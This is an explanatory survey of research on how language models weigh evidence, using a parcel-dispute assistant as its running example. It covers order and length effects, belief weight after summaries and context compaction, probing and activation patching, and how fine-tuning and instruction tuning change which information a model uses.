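| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 |
| Qwen3, answering directly | +0.69 |
| Qwen3, reasoning first | +0.20 |
| Ibis0, answering directly | +0.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 |
| Ibis0, reasoning first | −0.27 |

The three Ibis0 models are fine-tuned versions of the Qwen3 model in the table, so comparing them with it is close to the comparison the parcel company needs, although fine-tuning also improved the forecasts. The classifier made the best forecasts of all the models and had the largest bias. Its training may not have caused the bias, because the original model's uncertainty interval, 0.21 to 1.18, includes the classifier's value. The version fine-tuned to state a probability directly had less bias than the original. Reasoning before answering lowered the bias by about half a deciban both before and after fine-tuning.

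These effects are small. A bias of 1.01 decibans would raise a probability of 50% to about 56%. Order can matter far more on other tasks, as it did for one Qwen model in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios. A test needs to compare more than two positions. The version of Ibis0 that answered directly responded as strongly to evidence in the last position as in the first, so comparing only those two would have shown no bias.

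Order also affects how models settle disagreements between documents. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions with about nine web documents each. Given one document on each side, all four models kept their original answer more often when the document supporting it came first. For Llama 3.1 70B the difference was 3.5%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning hardly changed the models' probabilities, unlike in the experiments of Igoe and colleagues. This may be because Naphade asked for the reasoning only after the model had given a first answer.

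Long files also repeat text. If every reply in an email chain quotes the customer's original complaint, the assistant may read that complaint eight times. Naphade gave models up to ten documents that opposed their initial answer, either all different or all paraphrases of one document. Llama 3.1 70B changed its answer in 62.9% of cases with different documents and 69.8% with paraphrases. The other three models also changed their answers more often with paraphrases, by 6 to 12 percentage points.

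Paraphrases had an advantage only as they accumulated. With one or two documents, Llama changed its answer more often when the documents were different. Repetition also affected Llama less when the input already contained a document on each side, though some smaller models still responded more to paraphrases. The parcel company's files contain both the log and the complaint, so quoted copies may sway the assistant less than Naphade's main figures suggest. The company could check by deleting the quoted copies and rerunning the file.

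### Adding irrelevant text

Adding text to a file usually moves the evidence too, so an experiment on length has to separate the effects of length and position. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) did this by adding whitespace, because it contains nothing to distract the model. The whitespace went either between the evidence and the question or before both, leaving the evidence next to the question. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B lost accuracy in both cases, and the paper concludes that length alone hurts performance.

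*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) casts doubt on that conclusion by comparing several kinds of filler. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-1.5B on MMLU, the set of exam questions, with about 4,000 tokens of context:

| Filler | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9% |
| Whitespace | 36.0% |

Masking prevents the model from attending to the filler but leaves everything else in its place, so Du and colleagues had used it to measure the effect of length alone. But masking also leaves long gaps between positions, which a model never encounters in training. In a retrieval task with 32,000 tokens, masked filler lowered accuracy by 46 points, while the same filler did not lower it when the model could read it. Some of the damage that earlier studies attributed to length therefore probably came from unusual filler. It is unclear how much,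 because the researchers did not test readable filler on MMLU beyond 4,000 tokens.

Other studies with irrelevant text disagree about whether accuracy falls:

- Accuracy stayed about the same in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026). The researchers gave models batches of items and added sentences such as "The sky is blue" to each item, which raised its average length from 136 to 326 tokens.
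- The result was mixed in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026). Padding prompts to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens did not hurt models in general, but some lost a lot of accuracy when the padding was English text.
- Performance fell in *When Refusals Fail* (2025), where 200,000 tokens of random padding cost a model 10 percentage points on harmless tasks.

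*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) helps explain why damage doesn't always increase with length. The researchers put 1 to 300 tokens of irrelevant text before a question and measured how much the text lowered the model's score for the correct answer. The damage stopped growing at about 50 tokens. It depended on the text's content and stayed about the same when the text came after the question.

Moderate amounts of ordinary filler therefore often do little harm, but strange filler and extremely long inputs can do a lot. The parcel company's emails differ from filler because they discuss the same parcel and may contain evidence of their own. Any such evidence would reduce the log's share of the total weight, as information integration theory predicts.

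All these length experiments measured how well models performed, not how much a cue influenced their answers. To measure that influence, the company could swap the two sources' track records in a short file and again in a long one. If the swap effect is 50 points in the short file and 20 in the long one, the added pages have reduced the influence of the records. Placing the same pages before the evidence in one test and after it in another would help show whether the cause is the extra text or the evidence's new position.

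### How many observations a belief is worth

A summary calls for a different measurement, because it can preserve an estimate and lose the amount of evidence behind it. Suppose one coin has come up heads once in two tosses and another has come up heads 20 times in 40. If we start by treating every possible bias as equally likely, the probability of heads on the next toss after $k$ heads in $n$ tosses is

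$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

This gives 2/4 for the first coin and 21/42 for the second, so both estimates are 50%. If each coin comes up heads once more, the first estimate rises to 3/5, or 60%, and the second to 22/43, or about 51%.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current estimate the content of a belief. Its weight is the number of new observations that the estimate is worth when the model revises it. To measure the weight, they give a model evidence with a share $\pi$ of heads, add $m$ new tosses with a share $\kappa$ of heads, and ask for an estimate. After repeating this with different shares, they fit

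$$p_{\text{post}} = c + a\pi + S\kappa$$

Here $a$ is how strongly the old evidence still affects the revised estimate, $S$ is how strongly the new evidence affects it, and $c$ is a constant. The belief weight is

$$w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

An ideal observer who has seen $n$ old tosses has $a = n/(n+m+2)$ and $S = m/(n+m+2)$, so $w = n$.

The parcel company could treat each earlier dispute as a coin toss, with heads meaning the driver was right. Suppose the file describes 64 earlier disputes and the company adds 16 new ones. The last two columns give the estimated probability that the driver is right in the next dispute.

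| Driver right, old disputes | Driver right, new disputes | Ideal observer | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25.6% | 32% |
| 25% | 75% | 35.4% | 48% |
| 75% | 25% | 64.6% | 52% |
| 75% | 75% | 74.4% | 68% |

When the old share rises by 50 points, the assistant's estimate rises by 20 points, so $a$ is 0.4. When the new share rises by 50 points, the estimate rises by 16 points, so $S$ is 0.32. The weight is 16 × 0.4 / 0.32 = 20. The assistant gives 64 old disputes the weight of only 20 new ones. For the ideal observer, $a$ is 0.78 and $S$ is 0.195, so the weight is 64.

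Because the weight is a ratio, a general loss of confidence doesn't affect it. If fine-tuning pulled all of the assistant's estimates halfway towards 50%, $a$ and $S$ would both halve, and $w$ would still be 20.

### A record and its summary

Li and colleagues used this method on nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They presented the same evidence either as a record, which listed every toss in order, or as a summary, which gave only the numbers of heads and tails. An ideal observer would treat the two formats alike, because the order of the tosses doesn't matter.

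The simplest test needs no regression. The researchers picked pairs in which a record and a summary of 64 tosses led a model to estimates within two points of each other, then added the same 16 new tosses to both. They did this with the six models they ran themselves. In four, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary, and Qwen3-32B responded to both in the same way.

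The weights also depended on whether the researchers asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the probability of heads on the next toss. The table shows how much weight five of the models gave to 64 observations.

| Model | Record, next 100 | Summary, next 100 | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
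| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 8.7 | 27 | 25 |

The nine models gave 64 observations the weight of 20 to 53 when they were presented as a record, and of 9 to 151 when they were presented as a summary. Larger models came no closer to 64 overall, though the three largest treated the two forms nearly alike when asked about the next toss. The count in a summary had little effect on the three smallest models. When the count rose from 8 tosses to 64, the weight changed by a factor of 0.7 to 3.5, depending on the model and the question, rather than 8.

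Even a line break could change how strongly new evidence affected a model's prediction. When 16 new tosses followed a record of 64 on a separate line, Llama 3.1 8B's prediction of the next toss responded to the new tosses with a slope $S$ of 0.36. When the same tosses continued the old line, the slope was zero. An ideal observer's slope is 0.20 in both cases.

Li and colleagues propose that these models reread the text each time rather than keep a count of the evidence behind an estimate, and that the weight depends on what they pick up. To test this, they prevented later parts of Llama 3.1 8B's input from attending to the first 48 tosses in a record of 64. The record kept only 34% of its effect on the current prediction and 29% of its weight, even though the model had processed the last 16 tosses with the earlier ones in view.

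In a second test, the researchers gave the model an estimate without any supporting text by adding a vector to its internal activations, which shifted its prediction as a different record would have. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, 16 new tosses removed most of this shift, while an unrelated passage of the same length left it in place. But in Qwen3.8-27B, the shift persisted through new tosses at least as well as a real record's effect did. The explanation may therefore not apply equally to all models.

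The difference between records and summaries disappeared when models reasoned before answering. In the three models tested this way, 64 observations carried the weight of 58 to 67, whether given as a record or a summary. The models wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion from the total. They sometimes miscounted long records and usually based their answers on the wrong count when they did. After a record of 64 tosses and a new segment, the answer matched the true counts in 64% to 79% of cases, compared with 94% to 99% after a summary. Reasoning about the record took more than twice as many tokens as reasoning about the summary.

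Newer proprietary models came closer to the ideal. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave 64 observations a weight of 58 to 64, whether they came as a record or a summary, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gave them 66. Opus reasons before it answers, and users can't switch this off. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a record a weight of 67 to 72 but a summary only 39 to 49. Li and colleagues could see only these models' replies, so they couldn't tell whether the weight arises in the answer or in earlier computation.

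Coin tossing is a narrow task, and real evidence rarely consists of equally informative observations. The researchers also had only sampled answers from the three largest open models, not their token probabilities or activations. Before testing the three mid-sized models, they registered seven predictions based on the smallest ones. Of the 14 results they could evaluate, 8 met the prediction, which suggests that patterns found in one group of models may not carry over to another. They compared different models and different inputs, but did not test whether fine-tuning changes how a model weighs evidence.

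Igoe and colleagues also found that models updated by the wrong amount on real evidence. They measured how well changes in a model's probabilities matched how often hypotheses turned out to be true. The measure is a slope, which is 1 when updates are the right size and lower when they are too large. Every model's slope was below 1. The classifier made the best forecasts but had a slope of 0.41, so its updates were about 2.4 times as large as they should have been. The version of Ibis0 that stated a probability directly made worse forecasts but had a slope of 0.89.

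### When software compresses the history

Many AI agents replace their own history with summaries, a step that developers call compaction. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), the software usually does this when the conversation fills 90% to 95% of the context window. It prompts the model to summarise its progress, then starts a fresh context with that summary. In the coding agent of *FrogNano* (2026), each compaction removes 90% to 96% of the history's tokens.

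Compaction can happen many times in one task, and each new summary builds on an earlier one. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex shows users a warning that long threads and multiple compactions can make the model less accurate.

What a summary keeps depends partly on the instructions for writing it. The default prompt in *CompAct-Bench* (2026) instructs the model to preserve key facts, decisions, the results of tool calls and whatever it needs to continue, but not the number of observations supporting each fact. If the parcel assistant followed such a prompt, it might reduce both "right in 1 of 2 disputes" and "right in 20 of 40" to "the driver is right half the time". *KVMem* (2026) makes the general point that when two histories lead to the same summary, no model can recover the difference from the summary alone.

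Li and colleagues tested something similar by giving models a rate without a count, as a report from a source with a stated accuracy. The weight models gave this rate varied widely. When asked about the next 100 tosses, Llama 3.1 8B did not revise the rate after 16 new tosses, while the other five models the researchers ran themselves gave it weights from 11 to 288. The three proprietary models gave it weights of only 0.7 to 2.1. When the prompt told models to assume a probability, most of them did not revise it, whatever they saw next. A summary that turns a tentative finding into a rule could therefore make the assistant ignore later evidence.

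Suppose the parcel assistant estimates from a driver's history that he is right 75% of the time. The company then adds 16 new disputes, and he was right in only four of them. If the history has a weight of $w$, the revised estimate is about $(0.75w + 4)/(w + 16)$, ignoring the small effect of the starting assumption. With the correct weight of 64, the estimate falls to 65%. With a weight of 9, the lowest that Li and colleagues found for a summary, it falls to 43%, and the assistant may start to side with customers. With a weight of 151, the highest they found, it falls only to 70%. The estimate is 75% in all three cases before the new disputes are added, so checking the assistant's answer immediately after compaction would not reveal the difference.

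New information can also have less influence after it is summarized. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compared an agent's next action when the latest part of its history was intact, compressed or missing. Compression weakened the effect of recent updates, which can include changed goals and failed tool calls. If the customer withdrew the complaint yesterday and the software compressed the file overnight, the assistant might act as if the complaint still stood.

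The parcel company can test for this by keeping the model, prompt and settings fixed and changing only the form of the history, as *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) does to compare compression methods. The company would give the assistant the full file in one run and the summary in another, add the same new facts to both, and compare how far the answers move. The new facts should favour the driver in some files and the customer in others, because otherwise the company couldn't tell a change in belief weight from a general leaning towards one side.

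If the answers move by different amounts, the company can't apply a standard correction, because summaries made some models too easy to sway and others too hard. Li and colleagues recommend that summaries preserve the weight of a belief, but caution that including the count helps only if the model calculates with it. Where the evidence can be counted, the company can encourage this by asking the assistant to write out the old and new counts before it answers.

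The company could also save the full record and let the assistant search it. *You don't need long context* (2026) recommends this because an agent that records coin tosses in a summary of fixed size must eventually lose some outcomes. The full record preserves them, but the assistant still has to recognise when the summary isn't enough.

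## Information a model represents and information it uses

The parcel assistant turns a full file or a summary into activations, the numbers that each layer of its network passes to the next. Suppose the company fine-tunes the assistant, and the influence of the track records on its answer drops from 50 points to 5. The activations may no longer contain the records, or they may still contain them while the answer barely depends on them. In experiments on small networks, further training usually left such information in place even when decisions stopped using it, and the networks lost no reward.

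An investigator with access to the activations can ask three separate questions about the track records:

- Can someone read the information out of the activations? If so, the model represents it.
- Does the decision depend on the information? If so, the model uses it.
- How much of the activations' variation from file to file goes with the information? This is the share of variance that the model allocates to it.

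### Reading information out with a probe

A probe is a simple predictor that an investigator trains to read a piece of information from a model's activations. The company could build one for the track records as follows:

1. Collect 2,000 files. In half of them the driver has the better record, and in the other half the customer does.
2. Run the assistant on each file and save the activations at one layer, at the last token before the answer.
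3. Train the probe on 1,500 of the files. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and picks the driver if the total is positive.
4. Test the probe on the other 500 files.

If the probe picks the right source in 95% of the test files, those activations represent which source has the better record. The assistant's own parameters don't change.

A powerful probe might learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed checking for this by giving every word a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising it. On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe predicted parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random labels with 71.2%. A more complex probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success is much weaker evidence about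 the activations.

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information is present. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to decide whether one sentence implies another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task because it never varied. Yet a probe identified the tense of new sentences from one of these models' representations with 82.8% accuracy, almost the same as the 82.9% for a model trained on mixed tenses. Guessing would give 50%. Much of this information came from the models' pretrained word vectors. The probe's accuracy fell to about 61% when similar models started from random vectors.

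Similarly, if the reference version of the parcel assistant represented the track records, the fine-tuned version may still represent them, even if using them did not help in its new training.

### Swapping activations between two runs

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, tests for use. It works as follows:

1. Take a matched contrast in which the driver has the better record in the base file and the customer has it in the source file.
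2. Run the assistant on the source file and save the activations at one layer and position.
3. Run it on the base file, replace the activations at the same place with the saved ones, and let the remaining layers continue.
4. Compare the answer with the one that the assistant gives to the base file without the replacement.

Suppose the log-odds of "delivered" are 1.5 for the base file and −0.5 for the source file, a difference of 2.0. If the replacement lowers the base file's log-odds to −0.2, it has produced 1.7 of that difference. The files differ only in the records, so the activations at that place must carry most of the records' effect on the answer.

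The investigator can also swap just one direction in the activations, such as the one a probe reads. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source activations and $d$ is a direction of length 1, the patched activations are

$$h = h_b + d\,d^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$$

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced another approach, which is to remove the information and see whether performance drops. But removal can do other damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared an older removal method with random removals as a control. In two of three cases the random removals affected performance more, so any drop from the older method was weak evidence that the model needed the information. Two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, passed this check.

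Both kinds of test have found information that a probe can read but that has little effect on the answer. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer networks on nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, a network has to find the last bracket still open. A probe could read how deeply nested each position was, but removing this information did not lower accuracy on the harder sequences. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4. Further interventions suggested that the network did use depth to compute the link between partners. So a model may still use information even if removing it at one place has no effect.

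Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a larger model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. They instructed it to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly and used a probe that predicts from its activations whether a statement is true. They split the activations into thousands of features and removed some. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap was smaller, at 12% against 8.5%.

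### When an intervention misleads

Swapping part of the activations can create a combination that never occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Such a combination is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use and produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem with extra training that keeps patched states closer to natural ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) objects that this training reduces unnatural states in general without targeting the harmful ones.

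Researchers disagree about how often dormant pathways mislead them in practice. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports a case in which swapping one direction activated such a pathway, but other researchers dispute this interpretation.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) suggests checking methods that learn which direction to swap by also swapping the whole state at the same place, which involves no learning. Training often rewards these methods for changing the answer as much as possible, so an investigator should not treat a larger learned effect as stronger evidence. In one test on a movie review, a learned direction moved a small Qwen model's answer three times as far as swapping the whole state did. This is possible because the effects of separate parts of the state roughly add up. If one direction moves the log-odds by 6 and the rest of the state moves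 them by −4, the whole state moves them by only 2. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the method to match the network's actual effect instead, most of the excess disappeared.

The test can become meaningless if investigators may transform the activations in arbitrarily complex ways before swapping them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that investigators can then match almost any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, the researchers obtained a perfect match with randomly initialised language models that could not do the task. Allowing only linear transformations avoids this problem, but the test can then miss information that the network stores in a non-linear form.

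### What further training does to ignored information

An investigator can avoid these problems by changing the input instead of the activations, since the model then processes two ordinary inputs. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, a separate study from the coin-toss experiments, using artificial worlds where they knew exactly which information did not affect the reward.

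In the main world, two hidden variables, the task variable and the ignored variable, change independently over time, and each token gives a noisy clue about both. We can write the six tokens as A1, A2, B1, B2, C1 and C2, where the letter depends on the task variable and the number on the ignored variable. The researchers first trained small networks to predict the next token, which requires estimating both variables. They then trained the same networks to choose a token at certain points, and rewarded them if its letter matched the task variable. The number didn't affect the reward, so A1 and A2 were equally good answers.

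The researchers isolated the effect of the ignored variable by comparing pairs of histories with the same letters but different numbers, such as A1 B2 A1 and A2 B1 A1. Both histories support the same estimate of the task variable, so every choice has the same expected reward after either one. Any difference in the network's choices must come from the ignored variable. The average difference over thousands of pairs measures how much the network uses that variable.

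The ignored variable has three states. The first usually produces the number 1, the second usually produces 2, and the third produces either equally often. A network that assigns all its probability to the third state and one that splits it evenly between the first two make the same prediction for the next number but different predictions for later ones. Li and colleagues therefore used separate probes for the part of the estimate that affects the next token and the part that affects only later tokens.

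The table gives results for four-layer transformers, as multiples of the value before further training. The penalty in the first row is for moving away from the original model.

| Further training | Readable, next-token part | Readable, later-token part | Use in decisions | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
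| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 0.97 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.53–0.67 | 0.07–0.10 |
| Long supervised fine-tuning with strong weight decay | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.002 |

The networks in the first two rows earned almost the same reward, 0.691 and 0.693. The first used the ignored variable as much as the original did, while the second had nearly stopped using it in its decisions.

Li and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. Information is rescaled if it stays readable and in use but accounts for less variance, as in the first row. It is rerouted if it stays readable but the decision stops depending on it, as happened after supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned network's next-token predictions still responded to the ignored variable at 0.56 of the original level, while its choices responded at only 0.15. Information is erased if a probe can no longer read it.

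To erase the information, the researchers had to apply strong weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's parameters, for ten times the usual number of steps. The part relevant only to later tokens was still 0.69 times as readable after 10,000 steps and 0.30 times after 30,000, and had almost vanished by 50,000. With the penalty, 0.64 of it remained after the same treatment.

### Why the penalty preserves preferences

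Reinforcement learning with this penalty maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original model. If $q(a,h)$ is the expected reward of answer $a$ after input $h$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(a \mid h) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)\, e^{q(a,h)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the original model's probabilities. As the derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows, training multiplies each original probability by a factor that depends only on the reward. Two equally rewarded answers get the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same.

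Suppose the parcel assistant gives a verdict and names the source it relied on, but the reward checks only the verdict. In a file where the parcel arrived and the driver has the better record, the original model might give these probabilities:

| Answer | Reward | Original | After training, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered, according to the log | 1 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Delivered, according to the customer | 1 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
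| Not delivered | 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The assistant becomes more accurate but still favors the log over the customer by three to one. If the original assistant favored the customer by three to one whenever the customer had the better record, that ratio would also stay the same, so the track records would affect the choice of source as before.

Supervised fine-tuning has no such constraint, because the people who write the examples choose among the equally good answers. If staff always wrote "according to the log", the assistant would learn to write it regardless of what the records showed, and its verdicts could be just as accurate. If staff chose their wording based on the records, the assistant could learn to do the same. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the example answers did not depend on the ignored variable.

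The penalty preserves the effect of ignored information on log-odds, but its effect on choices can still shrink. When only one answer earns the reward, training with a small $\beta$ pushes that answer's probability close to 1, where the same shift in log-odds changes the probability very little. In a version of the experiment with one token for each letter, the formula predicted that the ignored variable would shift the choice probabilities by 0.154 with $\beta = 1$ and by 0.008 with $\beta = 0.04$. The measured shifts in the trained networks were 0.154 and 0.009. The parcel company could therefore measure a smaller swap effect even though the records move the log-odds as much as before.

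The formula describes the best possible result, which real training may not reach. According to *ARMOR* (2026), a model can drop many good answers with little penalty, because the penalty mainly discourages answers that the original model would rarely give. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that maximising expected reward itself pushes a model towards a few answers, so the penalty needs careful tuning. The networks of Li and colleagues closely matched the formula when $\beta$ was at least 0.04. With GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the protection failed when $\beta$ was lowered past some point between 0.02 and 0.003. Many current training recipes set $\beta$ to zero, so a provider's use of reinforcement learning is not enough to show that preferences survived.

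### Why less variance need not mean less information

Suppose the assistant stores the difference between the two track records as a number that one layer passes to the next. If training divides that number by ten and multiplies the next layer's weight on it by ten, the answer stays the same. A suitable probe can still read the number, but the number contributes a hundredth as much variance as before.

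Li and colleagues made this kind of change in trained networks, changing the ignored variable's share of variance by a factor of 20 to 100 while its readability and use stayed the same. Ordinary training often had a similar result. The share fell below a tenth of its original value in 172 runs, and in 153 of those the information remained at least 90% as readable as before.

Variance can also mislead when nobody has changed the model. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned an easy and a hard classification task and performed both perfectly on new data. The easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the hard one for about 5%. A comparison based on variance would mostly detect changes in the easy feature. This also matters for methods that search activations for differences without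 specifying a cue in advance.

With some probes, information that has only been rescaled appears to be lost. When Li and colleagues shrank the ignored information without removing any of it, an ordinary linear probe still explained 95% of its variation, but a probe with a penalty on large weights explained only 14%. Training can also move information to different directions in the activations. In networks trained with the penalty, these directions turned by 20 to 77 degrees. Probes fitted before the training then failed, but new probes could read the information. The parcel company should therefore train a new probe for each version of its assistant.

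Information that accounts for a smaller share of the variance is harder to use again. The researchers froze each network and trained a new linear readout on a task that needed the ignored variable. The readout learned the task in 154 to 244 steps on the original networks, but had not learned it after 2,000 steps on the networks with supervised fine-tuning.

### From small networks to language models

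Li and colleagues next examined three pairs of released Qwen models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, each made up of a base model and its post-trained version. The models read artificial sequences like those in the earlier experiments. Probes could read the hidden variables about equally well before and after post-training, and the share of variation they explained changed by at most 5 percentage points. In the later layers, a measure of how many directions the activations spread across fell by 12% to 19%. The activations were again compressed without a corresponding loss of readable information, but the researchers did not control what the developers had trained these models to do.

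For a controlled test, the researchers trained two base models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters with GRPO, again rewarding only the class of the chosen letter. When $\beta$ was 0.3 or more, preferences among equally rewarded letters returned to nearly their original strength within 1,000 steps. When $\beta$ was 0.04, these preferences first became six to nine times as strong on the log-odds scale. The researchers continued only one of those runs, and in it the preferences took between 4,000 and 10,000 steps to return to nearly their original strength.

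Without the penalty, the language models exaggerated their original preferences by a factor of ten to twenty. The small transformers in the main world had instead settled on one token for each letter, regardless of the history. Li and colleagues don't know why. Training without a penalty could therefore make a cue more or less influential, even if the reward doesn't depend on it.

The controlled test in language models did not include supervised fine-tuning, so the contrast between 0.15 and 1.00 comes only from small networks in artificial worlds. Those networks made single decisions that did not affect what they saw next. Nobody has yet measured the size of these effects in language models trained on natural tasks.

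## Instruction tuning and the choice between prompt and stored knowledge

The parcel assistant's answers also depend on facts it learned in training. Suppose it learned that a carrier doesn't deliver on Sundays, but a file contains a one-line notice that Sunday deliveries started last month. If the log records a Sunday delivery, the assistant's answer may depend on whether it follows the notice or the fact stored in its parameters.

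Instruction tuning trains a base model, which only continues text, to carry out instructions. It can change how often the model follows the prompt rather than its stored knowledge by 40 percentage points or more. The direction of this change depends on the model family and on how the prompt presents the fact. Benchmark scores can rise even when tuning makes the model rely less on the prompt.

### Measuring which source a model follows

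In a typical test, the model has to continue the prompt "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". It follows the prompt if it writes "basketball" and the stored fact if it writes "football" or "soccer". The contextual reliance rate is the share of such conflicts in which the model follows the prompt. If a model gives the prompt's answer in 60 of 100 conflicts, the stored answer in 30 and something else in 10, its rate is 60%.

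Ordinary questions can't measure this rate because the prompt and the stored fact usually agree, so the answer doesn't show which one the model followed. Even a reading comprehension test has this weakness if its passages are true and the model already knows the answers.

A conflict between the prompt and stored knowledge also requires that the model has stored the relevant fact. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, checked this by asking models for the same facts without the false statement in the prompt. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book in the test, so they have no stored answer to override when they repeat a false statement about an author.

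### Terse statements and coherent passages

In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They used 764 prompts for the Llama and Qwen models and 870 for Gemma, covering athletes' sports, official languages, company headquarters and capitals. Between 61% and 70% of the prompts were about athletes.

Each false fact came in two forms. The terse form was a single sentence, like the example about Messi. The coherent form added supporting detail, such as that Messi had been drafted into the NBA and was famous for his play on the court. The table gives the contextual reliance rates.

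| Model | Terse, base | Terse, tuned | Coherent, base | Coherent, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

After tuning, the models relied on the terse statement 41 to 50 percentage points less often, although we might expect a model trained to follow instructions to accept more of what users write. Little of this drop came from answers that matched neither source. In Gemma, such answers rose from 0 to 48 of 870, which explains at most 5.5 points of its 50-point drop. The models followed the coherent passage almost every time, both before and after tuning.

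The base and tuned versions received the same text, without a chat template (the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's). This makes the comparison fair, but people normally use tuned models with a template. Pandere and colleagues did not report benchmark accuracy, so the tuned versions may also have differed from the base models in general ability.

### The same attention heads with different weights

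Tuning could have produced this shift by building a new mechanism or by changing the strength of an existing one. To find out which, Pandere and colleagues examined the models' attention heads. Each layer contains several heads, which collect information from earlier tokens and add it to the activations at the current one. Earlier research had traced knowledge conflicts to a few heads in the later layers. Context heads push the output towards the prompt's answer and memory heads towards the stored answer, though the most influential heads often do both.

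The researchers first gave every head an attribution score, which estimates how much a small change in the head's output would change

$$L = z_{\text{prompt}} - z_{\text{stored}}$$

where each $z$ is the model's logit for one of the two answers. These scores are quick to compute, but they are only estimates.

They then tested the 20 highest-scoring heads with path patching, a more selective kind of activation swap. The investigator runs the model on the false prompt and on a copy with "basketball" changed to "soccer" throughout. Swapping only what one head passes to later parts of the network shows how much that head contributes to $L$. The resulting ranking agreed with the attribution scores in all six models, but the agreement was not statistically significant in any single model.

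In their third method, ablation, they replaced the outputs of the top five context or memory heads with an average value or zero, or amplified them, and then measured the reliance rate again.

Before interpreting the results, they set a decision rule:

| Important heads | Connections between components | Change in reliance | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the same | Mostly the same | Small | No real change |
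| Mostly the same | Mostly the same | Large | Same mechanism, reweighted |
| Mostly the same | Mostly different | Large | Same heads, rewired |
| Mostly different | Mostly different | Large | New mechanism |

The rule measures overlap by dividing the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. If two top-ten lists share eight heads, they contain 12 different heads, so the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. If they share nine, it is 9/11, or 0.82. Lists with an overlap above 0.6 count as mostly the same, and those with an overlap below 0.3 count as mostly different.

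The overlap of heads was 0.74 in Llama, 0.60 in Qwen and 0.82 in Gemma, while two random lists would rarely exceed 0.05. All three families therefore counted as reweighted, though Qwen barely met the threshold. Its 0.60 is the average of 0.67 for context heads and 0.54 for memory heads, so the memory heads alone would have fallen short.

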